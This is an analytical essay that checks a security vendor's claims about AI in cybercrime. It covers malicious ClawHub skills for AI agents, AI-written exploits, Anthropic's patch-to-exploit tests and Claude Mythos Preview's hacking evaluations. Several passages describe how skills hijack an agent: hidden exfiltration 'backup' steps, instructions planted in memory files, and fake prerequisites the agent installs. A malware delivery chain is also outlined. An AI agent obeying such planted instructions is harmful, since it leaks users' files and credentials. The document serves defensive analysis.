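Behavioural detection looks at what a program does. The computer still had to run LAMEHUG's commands, wherever they came from. A program opened from an email is suspicious if it suddenly lists the system's details, gathers documents from several folders and sends them away, however the commands are worded. Sysdig's advice on Jadepuffer follows the same principle. There is no legitimate reason for a Langflow server to create new virtual environments with full control of the machine, and the rapid renaming of thousands of model files is a sign of encryption in progress.

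A connection to a model provider is a weaker clue. An unknown program that contacts Hugging Face from a computer in an accounts department deserves attention, but at a software company hundreds of programs may contact it every day, and blocking the address would stop legitimate work. Defenders have to know which programs normally use AI, which is difficult if employees have installed their own programs.

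### Models on the victim's machine

ThreatDown also says that the newest variants "cut the cord entirely" by running a model on the target's machine, so that no provider sees the requests and no blocklist catches the traffic. It gives no source and names no example, and the Google publication cited for the preceding sentences contains no clear example either. QUIETVAULT used AI tools it found on its victims' computers, but such tools normally send prompts to a model hosted elsewhere. PromptLock comes closest, since it used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b without going through a commercial provider. But it was a prototype, and an attacker could run its model on a separate server that the malware connects to, rather than on the victim's computer.

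Attackers do use local models on their own systems. The server that Google found turning patches into exploits belonged to an attacker and was connected to several local models. A model on such a server does not depend on the victim's hardware, but an infected computer would still have to contact the server to use it, which creates traffic that defenders could detect.

The main difficulty in moving the model onto the victim's computer is its size. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, a 32-billion-parameter model like LAMEHUG's needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. Many office laptops have only that much in total, and Windows and other programs need some of it. OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b needs a machine with 16 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 4 gigabytes, which a newer laptop could handle, though slowly without a suitable graphics card. A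 1-billion-parameter model would fit on almost any computer but would make many more mistakes in its commands.

Malware that runs a model locally could also be detected, although ThreatDown writes that "the artifact worth scanning is gone". Such malware would have to bring a file of several gigabytes and the software to run it, then use much of the computer's memory and processor, all of which is easier to notice than a short message to Hugging Face. The exception is a computer that already has a model on it. Developers and AI companies routinely keep powerful graphics cards and large model files on their machines, so malware could use these, and the extra load would look normal.

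## Malicious add-ons for AI agents and unapproved AI at work

Criminals can also reach people through the AI agents those people install. ThreatDown's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in 2025 as Clawdbot, and it became very popular in January 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, users send OpenClaw instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it relies on an AI model, often Claude, to carry them out.

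OpenClaw can run commands, change files and send data over the internet. It needs this access to do useful tasks, such as opening and sorting someone's invoices. But VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, warns that an attack through OpenClaw could affect the user's entire system unless the user has isolated the agent.

A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, with instructions for a particular task. The folder may also contain programs for the agent to run. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares each installed skill's description with the task at hand and loads the full instructions when they seem useful. It then follows them with all the access it already has, so a skill for drawing charts can reach the same passwords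 as the agent.

In early February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The problem extends beyond OpenClaw because Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other agents use the same skill format.

### Skills that manipulate the agent

ThreatDown divides malicious skills into those that manipulate the agent and those that deceive its human user. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes skills of the first kind stealing passwords and keys, installing malware, and altering the files that store an agent's memory. Instructions planted in those files can remain after the skill is deleted. The agent reads them in later sessions as if they were part of its normal set-up, so a person who deletes the skill also has to check the memory files.

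These skills usually also do the job they advertise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, analyse a PowerPoint-editing skill that instructs the agent to always run a "backup" program on the finished file. The program sends the presentation to an outside server. Backups sound routine and many legitimate programs upload files, so a reviewer has to read the instruction and the program together to recognise the theft.

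Some skills cause harm without any malware. Unit 42 found one called money-radar, which offered advice on banks and brokerages. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 financial products before answering any question and always use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice users received at any time by editing the list.

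### Skills that deceive the user

ThreatDown presents the second kind as new in April 2026, when, it says, criminals changed their methods because scanners had started looking for harmful code in skills. Its example is real, but the method was already in use by the start of February, when the security company Koi published *ClawHavoc*, an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. Their instructions told users to install a fake "prerequisite" first. Windows users were told to download a file from GitHub, and Mac users to paste a command into a terminal.

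OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* traces this wave to a fake Polymarket trading bot published on 27 January. ClawHub did not start scanning skills with VirusTotal until February, so criminals were deceiving users before the scanning began.

The two kinds also overlap. The Hacker News describes the fake prerequisite as a trick on the user, while *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an instruction that the agent follows. Both can happen, because an agent with permission to run commands may install the "prerequisite" without asking. This was the main method of attack in the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, appearing in 86.3% of them.

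### The fake Polymarket guide

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events, including the next day's temperature. The skill in ThreatDown's example came with a saved blog post that promised to turn $100 into $8,000. The post argued that official US weather forecasts were accurate and Polymarket's odds were often inaccurate, so a bot could profit from the difference. The post named real services to make the story convincing.

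ThreatDown's *GachiLoader adopts AI skill lure* explains what happened to readers who followed the guide:

1. The guide sent them to a GitHub account, created for this campaign, to download a program named after Polymarket.
2. The program displayed an installation wizard with a progress bar and a list of files. The wizard was fake and installed nothing.
3. When the user clicked "Install", the program checked whether it was running on a researcher's test machine, asked for administrator rights and told Windows' built-in antivirus to ignore the folder it was about to use.
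4. It then started GachiLoader, a loader, which is malware whose job is to bring in other malware.
5. GachiLoader ran Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords from browsers and password managers, along with cryptocurrency wallets and email data.

ThreatDown's report says that GachiLoader's control infrastructure was on a blockchain (a public record that no single company can edit), so it was impossible to take down by conventional means. The technical post supports a narrower claim, that the blockchain held the address of the control server. The server itself was on an ordinary internet domain, which defenders can block and the registrar can suspend. The blockchain helps the attackers because they may be able to post a new address there that every infected computer can find.

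The report says the skill was on ClawHub, but the technical post doesn't mention the marketplace. Neither gives a number of downloads or victims.

### What "near zero" detection means

The skill's folder contained only a misleading article, so a scanner looking for harmful code there would find none. The malware was on GitHub and reached the computer only after a person chose to download it. To catch the skill, a scanner would have had to follow the link and examine the download, or recognise the guide as a typical lure. ThreatDown does not report what verdict ClawHub's scanners gave this skill, so any claim that it passed them is an inference.

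The "near zero" figure instead refers to the program that users downloaded. ThreatDown's report describes it as the detection rate "across major endpoint security products" (the security software on people's computers). According to the technical post, the figure is based on a VirusTotal result for one file, the main program of the fake installer. VirusTotal scans a file with roughly 70 antivirus engines, and only ThreatDown's own engine flagged this one.

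That is good evidence that the file was new to most antivirus companies, but weaker evidence that their customers were unprotected, because VirusTotal mainly checks files against known malware and bad reputations. A security product on a real computer can also react to behaviour, such as a new program switching off antivirus checks for a folder. Some products might have stopped the attack then or when Rhadamanthys started.

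ThreatDown sells the product that caught the file and had little reason to publicise a case that its own engine missed and a competitor's caught. One file chosen this way can't show which product is better in general.

### How many malicious skills there were

To show the scale of the problem, ThreatDown relies on a post on X by a researcher called @chiefofautism, who claimed to have found over 1,000 malicious skills within a month of ClawHub's launch. Techlomedia's *Over 1,100 Malicious Skills Found on OpenClaw Marketplace* gives the researcher's exact figures as 1,184 skills, 677 of them from one attacker. *ClawHavoc*, by the security company Antiy, also counts at least 1,184 malicious skills that had appeared on ClawHub, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) dates that count to 5 February and attributes 677 of the skills to the largest of 12 accounts. The researcher was therefore probably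 repeating Antiy's findings.

The claim has a better basis than a social media post, but Antiy's total includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Studies that examined a whole marketplace at one time found fewer. Besides Koi's audit and the work of Zhao and colleagues and Koc and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) looked at other marketplaces. *MalSkills* covers seven registries, including ClawHub.

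| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February | 341 | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub, 20 April | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May | 206 | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries, January | 157 | 0.2% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 on seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |

The share of malicious skills on ClawHub fell mainly because the marketplace grew about 23-fold between February and April. The studies also used different methods. Zhao and colleagues confirmed their cases by hand, while Koc and colleagues report 206 automated verdicts, which they say are not an estimate of how common malicious skills are. Manual checks can lower a count. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues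 and confirmed only 95 as malicious.

A few people were responsible for most of the uploads. Two publishers account for 88% of the skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and when Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills collected by Guo and colleagues, 193 remained. Antiy had named the largest publisher, hightower6eu, in February, but 354 of its skills were in the April data. Either ClawHub had left many of them up, or the data included archived copies.

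None of these studies counts victims. Infosecurity Magazine reported almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills by early February, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says the attackers inflated their download numbers. ThreatDown says ClawHub's most downloaded skill was malicious, but that ranking may also rest on inflated numbers. "Over 1,000" is a fair count of harmful uploads, but far fewer attackers made them, and the number of infected computers is unknown.

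### ClawHub's countermeasures

Within days of the first reports, ClawHub let signed-in users flag suspicious skills and began sending every skill to VirusTotal. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub approves skills rated harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescans all active skills every day. OpenClaw's developers cautioned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet". ClawHub later added its own review system, ClawScan, and in June a scanner from NVIDIA.

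Of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious, only 23 were still identifiable on ClawHub by 15 July, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious.

But new malicious skills kept getting through. Unit 42 found five between February and May, including one that carried 22 megabytes of filler text, probably because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed that skill in March, yet it was still available in mid-May. More worryingly, ClawHub's automated check passed another of the five, a skill for stock traders that contained the ordinary fake prerequisite, three months after Koi had described the trick. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

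Malicious skills are hard to detect partly because scanners look for different things. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, found that 82% of the skills flagged by any of three scanners were flagged by only one. VirusTotal caught 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, mostly because of the programs they contained. NVIDIA's scanner, which checks a skill's instructions to the agent, caught 14 of them.

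Stricter scanning also blocks harmless skills. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own rule-based engine, one of its several scanning layers, never blocked a harmless skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The best detector they tested caught 93% but wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless skills. At the same rates, it would catch about 580 malicious skills among the 66,157 in the April data and block about 4,100 harmless ones, a ratio of about seven harmless skills to each malicious one. NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing nearly half of the ClawHub skills in Yang and colleagues' sample. Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

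Other users offer little guidance. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 78% of skills had no stars and no comments.

### Three figures about shadow AI

ThreatDown treats malicious skills as part of the wider problem of employees using AI tools without their employer's approval. It supports this with three figures from other companies, but overstates what each one shows.

The first, credited to Netskope, is that nearly half of employees who use generative AI at work do so through personal accounts. This is a share of generative AI users, not of all employees. It also doesn't measure what they type, so an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an invitation counts the same as one who puts the company at risk by uploading the payroll.

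ThreatDown also writes that one in five organisations suffered a breach linked to shadow AI in 2025, citing IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach 2025*. IBM published that study during 2025, so it can't cover the whole year. Because the study is about the cost of breaches, it probably sampled only organisations that had suffered one. If so, the figure means one in five breached organisations, and the share among all organisations would be lower.

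The third figure, also from IBM, is $670,000. ThreatDown calls it the extra cost of a breach linked to shadow AI compared with "a standard incident", and Sivesind repeated it as an additional cost "per incident". Both descriptions are correct only if the figure compares breaches linked to shadow AI with other breaches. If it compares organisations with a lot of shadow AI to organisations with little, it includes breaches in which unapproved tools played no part. ThreatDown's summary gives no details of the comparison, so $670,000 is not a safe estimate of what one employee's unapproved chatbot would add to the cost of a breach.

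Even a comparison between types of breach would not prove that shadow AI caused the extra cost. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to notice intruders or poor at keeping records, and either could make a breach more expensive.

ThreatDown's explanation of the risk is stronger than its numbers. Someone who steals the login to an AI account can read its conversations and may reach the email, files and other services connected to it. Rhadamanthys collects the kind of saved passwords that would open such an account.

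### The count of exposed OpenClaw installations

ThreatDown says that about half a million copies of OpenClaw were "exposed on the public internet" by the end of March 2026. It cites a VentureBeat article whose title mentions 500,000 instances but does not call them exposed. The difference matters because outsiders can contact an exposed copy over the internet. A copy that only its owner can contact is much harder to attack directly, though a malicious skill could still compromise it.

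ThreatDown then states, without citing a source, that employees had installed most of these copies without their IT department's knowledge. An internet scan could not establish this, because it shows only that a machine answers at a certain address, not who set it up or whether an employer agreed. ThreatDown also describes users rushing to buy Mac minis to run OpenClaw, which suggests that many copies were on hobbyists' computers at home, though some employees may have installed it at work.

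ThreatDown adds that a public tracker recorded well over 100 security advisories for OpenClaw, a young and popular program, between February and April. That count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether attackers used them.

### The risk from approved tools

Company-approved tools can also be dangerous. An AI agent that a company sets up for its staff may have wide access to the company's systems, and an intruder who took over the agent could use that access.

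A useful precaution in such a case would be to limit what the company's own tool could do if someone else took control of it. Searching for unapproved software would not help, because the company would already know about the tool.

### Finding and governing AI at work

ThreatDown advises organisations to "find and govern" their shadow AI, and recommends the type of detection product it sells. Finding the tools is a sensible start, because nobody can remove a malicious skill from an agent they don't know about. But software on company computers won't detect an employee photographing a document and uploading it from their own phone. Monitoring what agents do can also produce false alarms. One of ThreatDown's examples is an alert that Claude Code was collecting information about the computer, which a programming agent may need to do for legitimate reasons.

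The report covers governance in much less detail. ThreatDown's earlier post on malicious skills is more helpful. It recommends keeping a list of installed skills, giving each agent access only to the files it needs, and checking the agent's memory after any suspicious behaviour, none of which requires a purchase. Unit 42 goes further and recommends verifying each publisher and reading a skill's files line by line. Few employees could do that, but a company could have one qualified person review a small set of skills and block the rest.

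Sivesind argues that employers should offer good AI tools instead of banning unapproved ones, because people turn to unapproved tools when the official ones are poor, slow to arrive or missing. He gives no data for this, but the reasoning is sound. Under a ban, employees still have the work they wanted the tool for, and those who use one anyway have a reason to hide it. An approved account also lets the employer require a second login step and close the account when the employee leaves.

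The argument is strongest for ordinary chatbots, where an approved version can do nearly everything a personal account can. It is weaker for an agent like OpenClaw, which can read any file its user can and follows instructions in skills written by strangers. A company could reasonably ban OpenClaw from computers that hold customer records or payment systems, and let employees try it on a separate machine with no access to either.

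## Exploits written with AI

Most of the intruders described so far used known flaws, weak passwords or stolen keys. Exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker are rarer, but Google reported a working one in May 2026 and said it believed criminals had developed it with AI. ThreatDown treats the case as a sign that hard-to-find flaws will soon be exploited.

### Google's zero-day of May 2026

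Google Threat Intelligence Group found the exploit while investigating well-known cybercriminals who were planning together to attack many targets at once. The exploit was a Python script aimed at a popular open-source tool, which Google did not name, that administrators use to manage computers through a web page.

The script bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. The attackers still needed a valid login for every system they wanted to enter, a requirement ThreatDown does not mention. This limits the exploit less than it might seem, because criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk and two-factor authentication is often what stops them from using those passwords.

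Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a patch. ThreatDown writes that Google disrupted the campaign "before mass exploitation could begin", but Google wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably hindered them.

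### Who found the flaw and who wrote the script

Google inferred the use of AI from the script. The code had textbook-style explanatory notes, detailed help menus and very tidy formatting. It also included a severity score, which experts assign to publicly known flaws. This flaw was not publicly known, so Google concluded that a model had made the score up. Criminals have little reason to add such notes or a score to their own tool. Google had "high confidence" that they had used an AI model, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini.

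These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it by reading the tool's code and then asked a chatbot to write the script.

Google's published argument that AI helped find the flaw is based on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the login code, so the software accepted something it should have checked. Traditional scanners are poor at finding such mistakes. Some feed a program unusual input until it crashes, and this code never crashed. A language model can detect from the code that the exception contradicts the rule. Careful human reviewers can too, and they did so long before language models existed. The type of flaw therefore makes it plausible that AI found it, but this is weaker evidence than the style of the script.

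Google expressed the same high confidence about both claims and may have evidence it did not publish. But it wrote only that AI had supported the work, so it is unclear how much the criminals did themselves. ThreatDown first reports the case as something Google "believes", but in the next paragraph writes that it "confirmed" that criminal groups use AI to "discover and weaponize" unknown flaws.

Whether AI found the flaw or only wrote the script matters for ThreatDown's forecast. If AI only wrote the script, criminals still need a skilled person to find each flaw, and zero-days will remain scarce until criminals get a model as capable as Mythos. If AI also found the flaw, a model that criminals could already use in spring 2026 was making zero-days somewhat less scarce.

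The number of zero-day exploits has risen, but not steadily. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* gives Google's monthly averages as eight in 2025 and 11 in 2026, with 22 in August 2026. The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January to August. If the 2026 average includes August, the other seven months averaged about nine, only slightly more than in 2025. The monthly totals also do not show which exploits AI helped to make.

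### Working backwards from a patch

Attackers can often locate a flaw from the patch that fixes it. They compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If only the new version checks the length of a file name, a very long file name probably triggers the flaw. Security researchers call such known flaws n-days, where n is the number of days since the flaw became public.

After finding the changed lines, the attacker still has to work out what input reaches the faulty code, make the program fail on demand, and turn that failure into control of the machine despite protections designed to prevent it. This is even harder with Windows and other closed products, because their makers publish only the compiled program, without most of the names and structure that help people read code. Few people could do this work, and it usually took them weeks.

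That delay gave defenders time to install patches. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) give some examples in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 analysis, Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

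AI is better suited to exploiting flaws that have already been patched than to finding zero-days. As Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains, a model looking for an unknown flaw may have to search a whole program, while one working from a patch mainly has to read two versions of the code and the software maker's notes. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send thousands of repetitive AI prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

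### Anthropic's test of 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how far AI can do this work by itself and published their results on 8 June 2026.

The first test used 18 recent patches to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages. Each model received the changed code, a severity rating, and working copies of the component from before and after the fix. It had no access to the internet or to the private discussion of the flaw. To show that it had found the right flaw, the model had to write a file that crashed the old version but not the new one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should not be able to reach.

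The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from Microsoft's short public notices, the compiled files and an automatic reconstruction of the code. To succeed, a model had to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account with few rights. This takes an exploit chain, in which each step makes the next possible.

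The researchers gave each model three attempts at every flaw. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's publicly available models in the tests:

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws that the model could trigger, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox flaws with a working exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws that the model could trigger, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
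| Windows flaws with a full exploit chain | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and triggering flaws, but much worse at turning them into exploits. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows chains cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each.

Those times are far shorter than the patch gap. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Firefox has an additional problem because its developers work in public. The fixes in the test appeared in its source code a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them, so attackers could study the fixes before users could install them.

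The results also cast some doubt on the ratings that companies use to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them. But triggering a flaw only crashes the machine, so this does not prove those 13 ratings wrong. The rating was more clearly wrong for one flaw marked "Exploitation Unlikely", which Mythos Preview used to gain full control.

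### The limits of the test

Anthropic turned off the models' safeguards for the study. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview at the time. Even without safeguards, no public model produced more than two Firefox exploits, and none produced a complete Windows chain. However, the public models were improving quickly. Opus 4.5 could trigger only two of the Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.8 could trigger 11.

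An exploit is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox test used only the JavaScript component. In the full browser, an attacker would also have to break another layer of protection that isolates web pages. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

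Xiao and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that a lone operator can now do this "with no specialized expertise". Experts prepared the files, built the test machines and wrote the programs that checked each result. A beginner would need a similar set-up, although someone could build one and share it, as the developer of ARTEX did with a tool for break-ins. The reported times are from the fastest successful attempts, so an attacker would wait longer on average.

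Even so, the study supports ThreatDown's warning about patches better than anything in ThreatDown's own report does. ThreatDown cites no measurements for that warning, although Anthropic had published the study six weeks earlier.

Some organisations are trying to shorten the gap. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. In May, India's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already using them, according to Hindustan Times. Faster patching does not help equipment that no longer gets patches. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks in October 2026 were no longer getting them.

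### From patch to attack without a person

Anthropic's models never attacked a real target. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google had "not yet observed" criminals or spies using fully autonomous systems against real targets. On 16 November Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had since found attackers automating both the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

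The evidence came from a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It held a program called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models, some of them running locally. According to Help Net Security, the program compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. It was therefore using flaws that the makers had already fixed, rather than zero-days. Hindustan Times adds that it worked around the clock, without a person approving each attack.

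The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of a break-in. One script installed back doors on web servers, and another removed back doors that rival attackers had left. Records suggested the operator was interested in French websites, particularly those in media, entertainment and education.

Google has not identified the operator. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes the activity to Russian speakers because of comments on the server. Information Age, in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, more cautiously writes that a Russian speaker may have developed the program, operated it or both. The comments were in a configuration file, which the person who installs a program usually edits. The operator therefore probably read Russian, but that is not evidence of a link to the Russian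 state.

One of those comments described the keys to the AI models as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" suggests that the operator was still trying the system out.

How well it worked is uncertain. NDTV points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected or establish that the data was stolen using an exploit written by exploit_agent. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, so the operator could have obtained some of the data that way. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made the strongest claim of success, telling Information Age that the attacker had used language models "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described only a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". The public evidence supports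 Costello's wording, though Vanderlee may have seen records that Google has not released.

Otto's headline also overstates the finding by calling this the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Google described AI automating two stages, finding a flaw and exploiting it, but has not shown that AI ran the rest of the operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a short post that also promotes the company's defensive products.

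### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign in August 2026 is much better evidence that attackers can use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws on a large scale. It targeted PaperCut, which offices use to manage printers. Two flaws in PaperCut together let an outsider without a password run commands on the server. Hindustan Times reports that some attackers were already using them in late August, and that security researchers working with AI built their own exploits within a day of the disclosure.

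According to NDTV, the security company GreyNoise found that one attacker deployed hundreds of AI agents, using OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model, to develop, test and launch exploits. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's server in just under four hours. The campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, and stole login details from 280 victims. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

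The number of victims is known for the PaperCut attacker, but Google has not given one for exploit_agent. GreyNoise did not show that the whole PaperCut process ran without a person. AI also contributed less to the speed of the last stage than it might seem, because an ordinary script can send a finished exploit to many servers at once. AI probably helped most by shortening the hours or days of work needed to prepare the exploit.

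### How good the exploits are

In June 2026, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint described AI-written attack code as much less impressive than Anthropic's study had that same month. He said that much of the AI-generated malware and many of the exploits that researchers had seen in real use were not very good, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. He thought attackers wanted to use AI to work on a much larger scale but mostly lacked the skill.

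Baker gave no figures, but other cases fit the description. The criminals behind the May zero-day apparently made mistakes that interfered with their own exploit. In October, after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work, most of them probably written with AI's help. Google also says attackers have to deal with details their models invent, and even targets that do not exist.

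Baker's observation and Anthropic's results are compatible. Xiao and colleagues measured what the best available model could do in a set-up built by experts, while Baker described what ordinary attackers were producing with weaker models and less skill. The set-up matters because it let the models run each attempt, see why it failed and try again. Someone who asks a chatbot for an exploit and posts the first answer skips those steps. The PaperCut attacker had agents test the exploits first, which may help explain why that campaign worked.

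Poor average quality is therefore only slightly reassuring. An attacker can install an old version of a program, test a hundred exploits on it and keep the one that works. If someone publishes the other 99, defenders have to check each one while looking for the real threat. Vanderlee expects automated campaigns to make up for lower success rates by reaching more targets, as apparently happened in the ARTEX attack on ConnectWise's customers.

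Attackers can also use exploits that other people have written. The agent that Unit 42 observed running on DeepSeek downloaded public exploits and tried them on its targets. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues". Working exploits for many of those flaws are already publicly available.

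## Claude Mythos and the flood of security patches

AI could find serious software flaws before Claude Mythos Preview existed. In 2025 an AI system called XBOW topped the rankings on HackerOne, a website where companies reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. ThreatDown still treats Mythos as the turning point, because it developed flaws into working attacks with little human help. ThreatDown also expects models this capable to flood organisations with patches.

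### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and its researchers described their tests the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports.

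They concluded that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check little of this in April, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret. It published digital fingerprints of some of the hidden reports, which will let it prove later that it already had them. The examples it did describe vary in severity:

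| Software | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Crash a machine over a network |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | Take full control of a file server over a network, without a login |
| Linux | Go from an ordinary user account to full control |
| FFmpeg, which plays and converts video | Crash the program, with little prospect of doing more |
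| An unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate | Corrupt the host machine's memory, though the model could not build a working exploit |

The OpenBSD flaw is the best known because it was 27 years old. It was in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code did not check where a reported range began, so an impossible value could make two contradictory conditions appear true at once. The system then tried to write to memory that was not there and crashed. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 and had several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would succeed.

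Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript component into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this ability had concerned them most and was one of the main reasons for restricting access.

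ThreatDown also repeats Anthropic's account that engineers with no security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. But these engineers worked at an AI company, so the account does not show what a criminal who cannot program would achieve.

Carlini and colleagues say the model found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Hired experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the experts first, so that rate may not hold for the rest.

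Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The researchers attributed its skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Other developers wanted the same improvements, so their models were likely to become good at hacking too.

### The simulated network takeover

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

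ThreatDown reports the takeover and the 20-hour figure but omits the success rate and the test conditions. The exercise assumed that the attacker already had access to the network, no one was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

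The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation than the seven failures. A criminal who attacks many poorly defended companies can make a good living from three successes in ten. But at a company that monitors its network, each failed attempt may reveal the intruder.

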